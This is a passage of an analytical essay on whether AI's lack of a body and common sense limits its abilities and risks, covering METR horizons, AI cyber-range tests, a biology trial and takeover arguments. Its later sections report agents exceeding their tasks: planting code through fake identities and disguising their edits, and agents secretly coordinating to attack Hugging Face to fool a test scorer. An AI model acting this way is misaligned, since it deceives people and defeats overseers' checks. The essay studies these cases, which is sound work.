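- A program that passes a test named "reading comprehension" comprehends what it reads.
- Intelligence is all in the brain.

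Most of the fallacies concern how people judge progress. On the first, Mitchell quotes the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared such claims of progress to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. She answers the last fallacy with the embodiment thesis, which draws on research in psychology and neuroscience that suggests concepts depend on perception, action and emotion. The brain structures that control thinking are richly linked to those that control sensing and moving, and people describe abstract things in physical terms, as when they "grasp" an idea. Mitchell concludes that human intelligence seems to be a "strongly integrated system" that includes emotions, a sense of self and common sense. She therefore doubts that a machine could be superintelligent without basic common sense.

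All this evidence comes from humans. Human reasoning evolved in bodies that already existed, so the two are unsurprisingly entangled, but that doesn't show that reasoning has to depend on a body. Mitchell herself claims only that it is unclear whether these attributes can be separated.

Some of her examples are also out of date. In 2021 she named self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions as technologies that had proved much harder to build than many people expected. Within two years chatbots could converse fluently, and Narayanan writes in AI as Normal Technology that self-driving cars are already on the road and much safer than human drivers. Housekeeping robots have still not arrived. The earlier forecasts were too optimistic, but chatbots became fluent without having bodies.

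### What a four-year-old has seen

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, says language models lack understanding of the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning (quoted in Gurevich and Blass, 2024, *On logic and generative AI*). He proposes a learned world model, a network that predicts how a situation will change, including as a result of the system's own actions. A system with a good world model could compare plans before acting.

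He supports this with a comparison of data. A large language model of the time trained on about 10 trillion tokens of roughly two bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun puts the information reaching the child's visual cortex at about 10^15 bytes. So:

text: 10^13 tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10^13 bytes

child's sight ÷ text: 10^15 ÷ (2 × 10^13) = 50

child's rate: 10^15 bytes ÷ (16,000 × 3,600 seconds) = 17 million bytes a second

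LeCun concluded that people learn most of what they know by observing and interacting with the world, and not through language.

The arithmetic is right, but bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. A child's view of the bedroom hardly changes from one moment to the next. High-definition video streams at about 5 megabits a second because software leaves out most of this repetition. At that rate, 16,000 hours would be 3.6 × 10^13 bytes, less than twice as much as the text. Text can be compressed too, though by less. Children born blind receive almost none of this visual data, and they still develop common sense.

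Even taken at face value, the comparison supports training AI on video, since a company can easily collect 16,000 hours of it. The argument for interaction is that a child who pushes a cup off the table learns what the push caused, while a recording shows only whatever happened in front of the camera. That is a good reason to expect robots to need practice, but it's less obvious that a lawyer's reasoning depends on physical interaction.

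Some of the gaps LeCun listed have narrowed since 2024. Gurevich and Blass explained that a language model used about the same amount of computation on every token, so it could not stop and think, and they knew of no solution. OpenAI released its first reasoning model later that year. The ARC-AGI-3 results showed that better note-keeping has also helped with memory. Neither improvement required experience of the physical world.

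### Reasoning without fixed rules

Narayanan argues, without relying on a theory of the body, that if common sense is hard for machines, reasoning in open domains must be hard too. He starts from the point that early reasoning programs worked only in closed domains. IBM's Watson later excelled in narrow demonstrations but failed in real-world settings that differed from its training. A legal dispute or a research project is an open domain, where many unstated facts might matter and picking out the relevant ones takes common sense.

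He also suggests that reasoning can't make up for missing facts. An AI system can't quickly become superhuman at medicine if the knowledge it needs doesn't exist yet, such as the results of drug trials that nobody has run. Doctors face the same limit, so it constrains how far AI can get ahead of people more than whether it can catch up.

Early reasoning programs are weak evidence about language models, because they contained only the knowledge programmers typed in. Narayanan's better evidence is that AI still can't replace human experts in law or scientific research. He concedes that a breakthrough could come tomorrow.

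### Learning about the world from text

The opposing case starts from the amount of information about the physical world that writing contains. If someone in a story drops a glass on a stone floor, the next sentence is more likely to mention broken pieces than a bounce. A network has to learn something about glass to predict such sentences well. Repair manuals, accident reports and novels supply many more examples, though they tend to leave out what their readers already know.

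Gurevich and Blass found one such omission on 29 April 2024, when they told Google's Gemini that they had put two animals of one kind and three of another into a closed space, and asked how many there would be. Gemini answered that there would be five, and still five a month later. Its answer left out the possibility that some would eat the others, die or have young. When they tried again in early May, Gemini did better, though it still lacked some real-world knowledge. They don't explain why it improved, but it did so without a body.

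Other evidence supports this. Wu and colleagues found that models had usually learned the fact they failed to apply. In Nguyen and colleagues' robot tests, general models did slightly better than models built for robots on tasks they had not practised. Models evidently learn a good deal about the physical world from text and pictures, but using that knowledge reliably is a separate problem.

Erdil (2025) adds in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that today's gaps are a poor guide to tomorrow's. He cites a 2016 article by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, whose table of what AI could do at the time does not include programming, mathematics, image generation or answering questions. Mitchell uses an article by Ng from the same year as an example of overconfidence, because Ng expected that AI could soon automate most mental tasks that take a person less than a second. Both criticisms are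 fair, since AI researchers have been too optimistic about skills that feel effortless and have failed to foresee other skills altogether.

Erdil prefers to reason from the brain, as he did in his article on Moravec's paradox. He again concludes that developers have enough computation and data and lack only an equally good learning algorithm, which he thinks evolution found with at most 10^45 FLOP. AI developers had used perhaps 10^30 so far and might use a thousand times more by 2030. If the algorithm is equally likely to turn up at any power of ten in between, their chance of finding it by then is:

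3 powers of ten ÷ 15 = 20%

He halved this to allow for errors in the model, then argued that the true figure should be well above 10%, because extra computation can make up for a worse algorithm. Spreading the probability evenly over powers of ten is a guess, so the percentage deserves little weight. The argument also assumes that developers have data like a person's lifetime data, which is part of what is in dispute. Mitchell could reply that they do not, because people gather data through their bodies, choosing where to look and what to touch.

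### Sixteen-hour tasks

If reasoning stalls without a body, the stall should show up in measures such as METR's time horizon. To calculate the horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks, mostly in software, and averages the times of their successful attempts. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve relating the model's success to human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works. It also doesn't mean that the model reliably solves half of all tasks of that length. For example, on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

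Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists the length of tasks that successive models could manage: about 30 seconds for the model behind the original ChatGPT, four minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, three hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That is about a 1,440-fold increase, with no sign of a stall.

Individual time horizon estimates are very uncertain. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and METR calls anything above 16 hours unreliable on that set of tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Equal steps on METR's chart also aren't equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed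 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

A better objection for a defender of the strong thesis is that METR's tasks resemble closed domains. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are scored by a computer, involve no other agents and seldom penalize mistakes. METR acknowledges this, and found that models do worse on messier tasks and when scoring covers the whole result.

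AI models may handle much shorter tasks inside AI companies than METR's trend suggests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal company data to report that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, though Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure. Estimates based on METR's trend are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap exists because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows it may be up to ten times as fast. Divided by ten, the METR-based estimates are still three to four times as long.

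METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but judgement is weaker. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

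Narayanan would expect these results, but they give the embodiment thesis little support. Designing a test doesn't require a body, and the lack of answers that a machine can check is a simpler explanation for the results.

### AI that works on AI

AI research is a demanding case because it combines programming, which a computer can often check, with decisions about what is worth trying. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude leads.

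METR spent 11 weeks from August to October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result, that scores on Anthropic's capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, tentatively about 80%.

If that is right, models without bodies are already speeding up the research that produces their successors. There are several reasons for caution:

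- The estimate depends on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 with different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.
- The baseline may be too low. As Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, METR warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.
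- Money may explain part of it. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.
- Outsiders can't check the conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

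The index also consists largely of tasks with clear answers, so it can show that progress in closed domains has sped up, but not that judgement has kept pace. A single year is too short to establish a lasting change.

People still make the decisions that matter most. According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, METR's view is that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). In a smaller study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave unpublished research questions to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the original questions rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, though they fit the same pattern of strong engineering and weak judgement.

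### Nine strong skills and one weak one

A single gap can hold back a system that is excellent at everything else. Suppose that a task needs ten different skills, that a failure in any of them ruins the result, and that the failures are independent. If a model is 99% reliable at nine of the skills and 40% reliable at the tenth, its chance of success is:

0.99⁹ × 0.40 = 37%

Improving the strong skills hardly helps, while improving the weak one helps a great deal:

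| | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Nine skills at 99%, one at 40% | 37% |
| Nine skills at 100%, one at 40% | 40% |
| Nine skills at 99%, one at 80% | 73% |
| All ten skills at 99% | 90% |
| A task that needs only the nine strong skills | 91% |

The strong thesis goes wrong in the last row. A missing skill limits only the tasks that use it. A model that can't grip a pipe won't repair a sink, but it can still prove a theorem. The weakness would hold back everything only if every task depended on it, and the progress in mathematics and software suggests that many don't.

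Developers can also work around a weak skill. A person can take over that part of the task, which is roughly how Anthropic's researchers use Claude. If failures are easy to detect, the model can try again. Five independent attempts, each with a 40% chance of success, give a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.6⁵). Retrying doesn't work for judgement when nobody can tell a good attempt from a bad one.

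Bottlenecks affect speed in a similar way. Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, but suppose it were true of 55% of the work and that AI did nothing for the rest. The whole would then go only twice as fast:

1 ÷ (0.45 + 0.55 ÷ 12) = 2.0

Even if AI did that 55% instantly, the overall speedup would be only 2.2 times. To go much faster, the company would need AI to help with the remaining 45%. But AI research mostly needs judgement, not physical skill, so a lack of dexterity wouldn't slow the research much. Faster research might even produce the methods that robots lack.

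### What would count as evidence?

The strong thesis would gain support if models kept improving at mathematics and programming over several generations but made no progress on open-ended work. It would gain more if physical experience fixed the problem. To test this, researchers could train two models with the same amount of computation and give only one of them a large amount of robot data. If the robot data improved that model's legal arguments or research plans, and not just its handling of objects, Mitchell's claim would look much stronger.

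If a model trained without robots began to design tests that METR's staff wanted to use, that would count against her view. If the improvement came after developers paid experts to grade open-ended work, the present weakness would more likely be due to a lack of feedback. LeCun's position would be stronger if training on video improved a model's judgement about everyday situations it had only read about.

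OpenAI's internal figures are worth watching because they come from its researchers' real work. If the length of tasks that models can complete in that work starts to double as fast as METR's horizon, progress on tidy tasks is carrying over to messy ones. Naam reports that from June to October 2026 that length grew much more slowly than it would have on METR's trend. This supports Narayanan's view for now, although five months is a short period and the figures depend on which tasks researchers choose to hand over.

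## Could AI cause a catastrophe without robots?

A robot that can't reliably put away a pen can't repair a power line, so AI systems still depend on people for their electricity and hardware. This is some reason to doubt that AI would cause human extinction. An AI that can't run power stations or make chips by itself would soon shut down if it killed everyone, and people who realised what it was doing could refuse to keep it running. It is a much weaker reason to dismiss the risk from a terrorist who uses AI, or from an AI that takes control and leaves people to do the physical work.

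### What AI still needs people for

Large models run in data centres, which need constant power and cooling. People operate the power stations, mine and refine the materials, and keep the chip factories running. Robots already do part of this work, but *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) describes most of the roughly 5 million industrial robots in use as machines that repeat one job, such as spray-painting cars. It cites a projection that about 82,000 humanoids will ship in 2026, which is one for every 43,000 of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers.

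Suppose that everyone stopped work and the electricity somehow stayed on. If 10% of an AI's computers failed each year and nobody replaced them, the share still running after 20 years would be:

0.9²⁰ = 12%

In reality the electricity would fail much sooner, because many power stations need regular deliveries of fuel and all of them need repairs.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, looked at the problem from the human side. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he describes how his team set out to find any way that an AI could kill every person on Earth. They concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team did not rule out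 extinction through a combination of pathogens or through very powerful greenhouse gases, but thought that either would be immensely hard to bring about. An AI would need four things:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to carry on without people, because some would survive the first disaster

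Vermeer's team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. If each had an independent 50% chance of being present, the chance of all four would be about 6% (0.5⁴). But they are probably not independent, since an AI that can run complex physical systems is likely to be good at planning and persuasion too. If the abilities and the aim always occurred together, the chance would be 50%. The number of requirements is therefore weak evidence of how safe people are.

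Vermeer's team also ignored anything short of extinction, including the collapse of society. A nuclear war that killed most people but left some survivors therefore didn't count, though it would certainly be a catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some people who estimate "p(doom)", the probability of an AI disaster, mean literal extinction, while others use a broader definition. Weak robots make extinction much harder for AI to cause, but they are less of an obstacle to disasters that leave some people alive.

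Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI wouldn't need to hurry, because once people had lost control, they would probably never regain it. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a shortage of robots in 2026 protects people forever. However, it assumes that the AI has already taken control and can keep its computers working in the meantime, which requires human labour until machines can do the job. The argument therefore depends on whether an AI could gain control while people were still doing that work.

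### Attacks on computers

Attacking computers requires less physical skill than any other route to harm. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can do this on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model tries to break into. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

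By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The model also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. That range focuses on the computers that control industrial machinery, and no model had completed it before.

Three extra successes in ten attempts could easily be luck (a standard significance test gives p = 0.37). Even if the improvement is real, it doesn't require the model to have become twice as good at each step. If all 32 steps were equally hard and the failures were independent, then:

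0.963³² = 30% and 0.984³² = 60%

Raising the success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% would double the completion rate. The same arithmetic suggests that a few well-placed defences could sharply lower the completion rate.

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had almost no defences. The networks were small, and the model started with access and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore built a harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December that both models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the totals as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

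There are still large differences between this test and a real attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several of them:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.
- A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended.
- The network had automatic protection, but no security team was watching it.
- It was small and had no real users.

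AISI nevertheless thinks the models can probably do more than it observed, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, on real software and hardware, the model had success rates of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, and solved none in the top category.

Criminals and governments are already using AI in attacks. In November 2026 an attack disrupted some online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, though the department kept paying benefits and pensions as normal. The prime minister said that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the government has not said who was responsible or which tools they used. The same article reports that, in the view of the National Cyber Security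 Centre (NCSC), recent AI-assisted attacks exploited familiar weaknesses but were faster, more persistent and cheaper than earlier ones. The NCSC expects repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*.

Even a successful attack on infrastructure would usually fall far short of causing mass deaths. To cause them, the attacker would have to damage essential machinery in many places at once and keep it out of action for weeks while people tried to repair it. Engineers can disconnect equipment, run some of it by hand and restore computers from backups, so physical skill gives the defenders an advantage at this stage.

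Low cost could weaken that advantage. Help Net Security reports that the median cost of a run in which GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy was $168. If real networks were as easy to attack, attacking 1,000 of them would cost about $168,000, and there might not be enough repair crews for all of them, but nobody has shown that real networks are that easy. The NCSC says it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own. It also warns that the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably get into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team.

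### Nineteen actions on the live internet

In the range tests, AISI had told the models to attack a simulated network. In July 2026, some agents went further and targeted real people. AISI had given agents a security challenge with open internet access, to match the resources of a human attacker, and had turned off some of the developers' filters. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and AISI described what it found in its *Incident Report*, published in August.

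In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%). These rates are rough because the runs weren't fully independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI added that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance.

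Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. It was trying to finish its task, and in some runs a faulty prompt had led it to believe that no solution existed within the rules. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents also behaved this way in some runs with correct instructions. AISI is not sure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. The incident is weak evidence about how often this would happen in normal use, but it shows that an agent can start working against people without any aim beyond its task.

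### Novices in a laboratory

Biology should be a better test of whether physical skill limits harm, since making a virus requires laboratory work. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory. About half could use the internet but no AI. The rest could also use the leading language models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone on standard techniques, and the virus involved is routinely used in research and isn't known to cause disease.

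The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). AI clearly did not make most novices competent at this work.

The trial was too small to rule out a useful amount of help from AI, because only nine people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. More of the participants with AI also reached almost every intermediate step.

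The results only partly support the idea that poor manual skill was the obstacle. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends on skills that people normally learn from a mentor, such as keeping samples sterile and judging by eye whether cells are healthy, but 55% of the internet group and 69% of the AI group succeeded. Assembling DNA was much harder than expected, and the models often gave wrong answers about it. Those mistakes were failures of knowledge, and newer models may make fewer of them.

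Hands-on skill did matter to some extent. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because a video shows how to handle things in a way that text does not. Participants also didn't have to equip a laboratory, obtain the materials, or combine the tasks into one project, as someone working alone in secret would. Success in the trial therefore doesn't mean that a person could make a weapon.

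Developers have been more cautious than these results might suggest. OpenAI has said that its models were approaching its "High" threshold for biology in June 2025, when the trial began. That threshold concerns help for people with limited training. In July, OpenAI began treating a new model as having reached it, as a precaution. The top threshold, "Critical", is for a model that could help an expert create a new kind of threat, or could do the whole job without people. OpenAI was judging what a model might make possible, while the trial measured what one group of people did with older models.

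Experts are more worrying users than novices because they already have the physical skills. A trained biologist can recognise a wrong answer and ask a more precise question, which many of the novices could not do. Hong and colleagues suggest this is one reason other studies have found that AI speeds up trained researchers' work. A model's inability to do physical work is no protection against misuse by experts. The remaining protections are the small number of experts who want to cause mass deaths, the difficulty of the work, and controls on materials and models.

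### Can an AI use other people's hands?

An AI without a robot body might be able to get people to do physical work for it. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, argued this in his essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He imagined hundreds of millions of copies of a roughly human-level AI working together. They could make money online and recruit people through manipulation, threats or sincere promises of better treatment once the AIs were in charge. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue similarly in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that an AI could use people to do physical work until it had built machines to replace them, and that most of those people would not need to know whom they were working for.

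Payment is the most ordinary of these methods and probably the most reliable. Many freelancers work for clients they have never met, and couriers don't usually ask why a customer wants a parcel moved. AI can also persuade people, at least on a small scale. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, it raised about three times as much for charity as professional canvassers did, although the sums were pennies. The evidence that AI can deceive people is weaker. In AISI's incident, the agent used fake identities but failed to convince the one person whose approval it needed.

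Working through people carries a risk of exposure, which grows with their number. Suppose that each recruit has a 2% chance of becoming suspicious and alerting someone who acts on it. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

10 recruits: 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18%

100 recruits: 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 87%

A large conspiracy would therefore probably fail. But if the jobs seemed so innocent that the chance was only 0.1% per person, the risk with 100 recruits would fall to about 10%. Much depends on whether a dangerous plan can consist mostly of innocent-looking jobs, and nobody has good evidence on that.

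In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that arguments like Karnofsky's confuse capability with power. They point out that a clever system doesn't automatically have money, legal authority or control of machinery. People and institutions grant these things and can limit them through audits, monitoring and restricted access. Defenders can also use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers can prevent misuse mainly by training models to refuse, because a request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster. They would put more effort into defences outside the model, such as filters on incoming email.

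AISI's incident partly supports both sides. The agent gained a little power by opening accounts that nobody had authorised, but an ordinary safeguard, a person reviewing code, stopped it from getting any further. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that this kind of safeguard can work even when the AI is very capable. Their argument is weaker over the longer term, because companies have strong commercial reasons to give agents more access and less supervision, so an AI could gain power without having to seize it.

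Workers who could refuse to keep an AI running would first have to know that something was wrong, agree about it and act together. The staff of a power station supply a whole region and don't know what each customer's computers are doing. Unless someone could tell them which data centre to disconnect, they could shut down an AI only by cutting off hospitals and homes too. If the AI ran on computers in several countries, people in each country would have to cooperate. So an AI's dependence on human labour gives people a way to stop it, but they might not do so in time.

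### Misuse and takeover

*Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), an article in *Science*, lists malicious use separately from an irreversible loss of human control. The distinction matters here because a lack of physical skill affects the two very differently. Vermeer wrote his four requirements for an AI bent on extinction, but they also help to compare these two dangers:

| | People who misuse AI | An AI that takes over |
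|---|---|---|
| A harmful aim | The people already have one | It would have to develop in the AI, perhaps as a by-product of a task |
| Control of physical systems | They have hands, equipment and perhaps accomplices | It would need access to machines or people who act for it |
| Help and secrecy | They need fewer helpers if AI does the desk work | It would need many helpers, most of them unaware |
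| Carrying on without people | Not necessary | Necessary only if it kills or loses its workers |

A terrorist group needs only enough skill to carry out an attack, and AI can supply some of the missing knowledge. The group doesn't need to keep chip factories running afterward. Better robots would add little to this danger, except by helping people who lack laboratory skills. AI's dependence on people for physical work therefore provides little protection against misuse, and the least against states and trained experts.

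The argument works best for takeovers, but only those that end in human extinction. An AI that planned ahead would have a strong reason to keep people alive for as long as it needed them, but no similar reason to leave them in charge. Colonial governments and slaveholders depended completely on the labour of the people they ruled, and some kept control for centuries. Revolts and strikes show that dependence does give workers some bargaining power, but it is poor evidence that they would stay free.

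The argument also depends on the AI taking its own survival into account. The agents in AISI's incident were trying to solve a security challenge, and nothing in the report suggests that they considered who would maintain their computers. An AI with a narrow goal could do great damage even if it couldn't survive the results.

Misuse and takeover can also overlap. A small group trying to seize a country has always needed the cooperation of officials, analysts and technicians, and many plots have failed because these people refused. AI could do much of their work without objecting. The group would still need soldiers, police and power workers, at least until robots could replace them, and the plot could still fail if enough of them refused.

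## Do mistakes of common sense make AI safer or more dangerous?

Mistakes of common sense could make AI safer, because serious harm usually takes many steps and a system that makes foolish mistakes seems likely to get at least one of them wrong. An AI that recommends walking to a car wash to get a car washed, for example, doesn't seem capable of planning a takeover. But foolish mistakes can also do harm without any plan, and they do more harm when the system is highly skilled. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' computers during tests, and those incidents provide evidence for both views.

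### Mistakes in a long plan

Suppose that a plan has 100 steps, that a system gets each step right 99% of the time, and that any mistake ruins the plan. If the mistakes are independent, its chance of success is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37%

For a 700-step plan, the chance is 0.09%. By this reasoning, a system would have to be almost perfect before anyone needed to worry about its long plans.

However, most mistakes don't ruin a plan if someone notices them in time. If the system catches and repairs nine errors out of ten, only 0.1% of steps go wrong for good:

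0.999¹⁰⁰ = 90%

Catching nine errors out of ten also raises the length of plan that succeeds half the time from 69 steps to 693. How often a system makes mistakes therefore matters less than how often it fails to correct them. Programming errors are often easy to catch because the program crashes or fails a test. Mistakes of common sense are harder to catch, because a model that recommends walking to the car wash gets no error message. Catching nine errors out of ten is plausible for software but probably optimistic for everyday judgement.

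A system can also retry a failed plan. Even without any error correction, if 1,000 independent copies try the 700-step plan, there is a 59% chance that at least one succeeds. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Many of the models in Opper's car wash test were wrong in every run, so running more copies of them would have helped very little.

Repeated attempts also require failures that nobody notices. Suppose that each step has a 0.1% chance of alerting someone who then stops every copy. The chance of staying unnoticed for 100 steps is:

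1 copy: 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 90%

10 copies: 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 37%

100 copies: 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.005%

Extra copies of an AI help with a task that needs only one success, such as finding one weakness in a company's network, but they hurt a plot that has to stay secret for months. Foolish mistakes do protect against that kind of plot if people notice them and respond.

### Would a clever AI know what people meant?

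A common worry is that a powerful AI would follow an instruction literally, with disastrous results. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the example of a superintelligent climate system that restores carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level by getting rid of the human population. In *We Shouldn't Be Scared by 'Superintelligent A.I.'* (2019), Melanie Mitchell doubted that a machine could be clever enough to do this and still lack the common sense to know that nobody wanted it.

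Steven Pinker made a similar argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He found it incoherent to imagine an AI brilliant enough to rewire human brains that would still cause havoc through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding". He thought intelligence includes the ability to work out what a speaker means and to choose an action that best satisfies conflicting goals. Yann LeCun relied more on the designers' common sense. In a public exchange with Russell in 2019, he argued that people able to build a superintelligent machine would hardly be foolish enough to give it a dangerous goal without safeguards.

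Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had answered Pinker's kind of argument in the title of a 2013 essay, *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. A system can understand what people want without tending to do it. Con artists, for example, understand their victims' wishes very well. Russell explained in *Of Myths and Moonshine* (2014) why a machine might do this. If a goal leaves out something that people care about, a system that pursues the goal as far as possible will often push the missing thing to an extreme. Suppose a program divides 100 engineers between building a product quickly and checking that it is safe, and its goal counts only speed. The best score comes from putting all 100 on speed, even if the program knows that its owners also want safety.

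Pinker and Mitchell are probably right that a very capable system would understand most instructions. Language models already pick up a great deal that users leave unsaid, despite the failures described in earlier sections. But a system that understands what people meant won't necessarily do it. Pinker includes a good balance of goals in his definition of intelligence, which makes it true by definition that an intelligent system would do what people meant. A system without that balance could still be superb at hacking and persuasion, and could therefore be dangerous whether or not anyone calls it intelligent.

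Part of Bensinger's argument has aged less well. He thought that programmers would have to specify an AI's goals before it was clever enough to understand them. Language models instead learn about human intentions from text first, and later training shapes how they behave, so developers can train them towards a concept they have already learned. This is a real advantage, but the later training reinforces whatever behaviour gets a high score from the graders or scoring programs, which may not be what the developer wanted.

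LeCun's safeguards work only if people install them properly and the system complies with them. In July 2026, OpenAI had both instructions and technical barriers, and neither stopped its agents.

### An attack based on a misunderstanding

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a specific weakness and retrieve a secret piece of text called a flag. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs are impossible to break into in the intended way. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the others.

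In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and gained access to private records and code.

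Early press coverage was kinder to the agents. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was looking for answers to the test. The transcripts contradict the first claim and complicate the second. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. However, they had read the paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this scorer worked so they could fool it.

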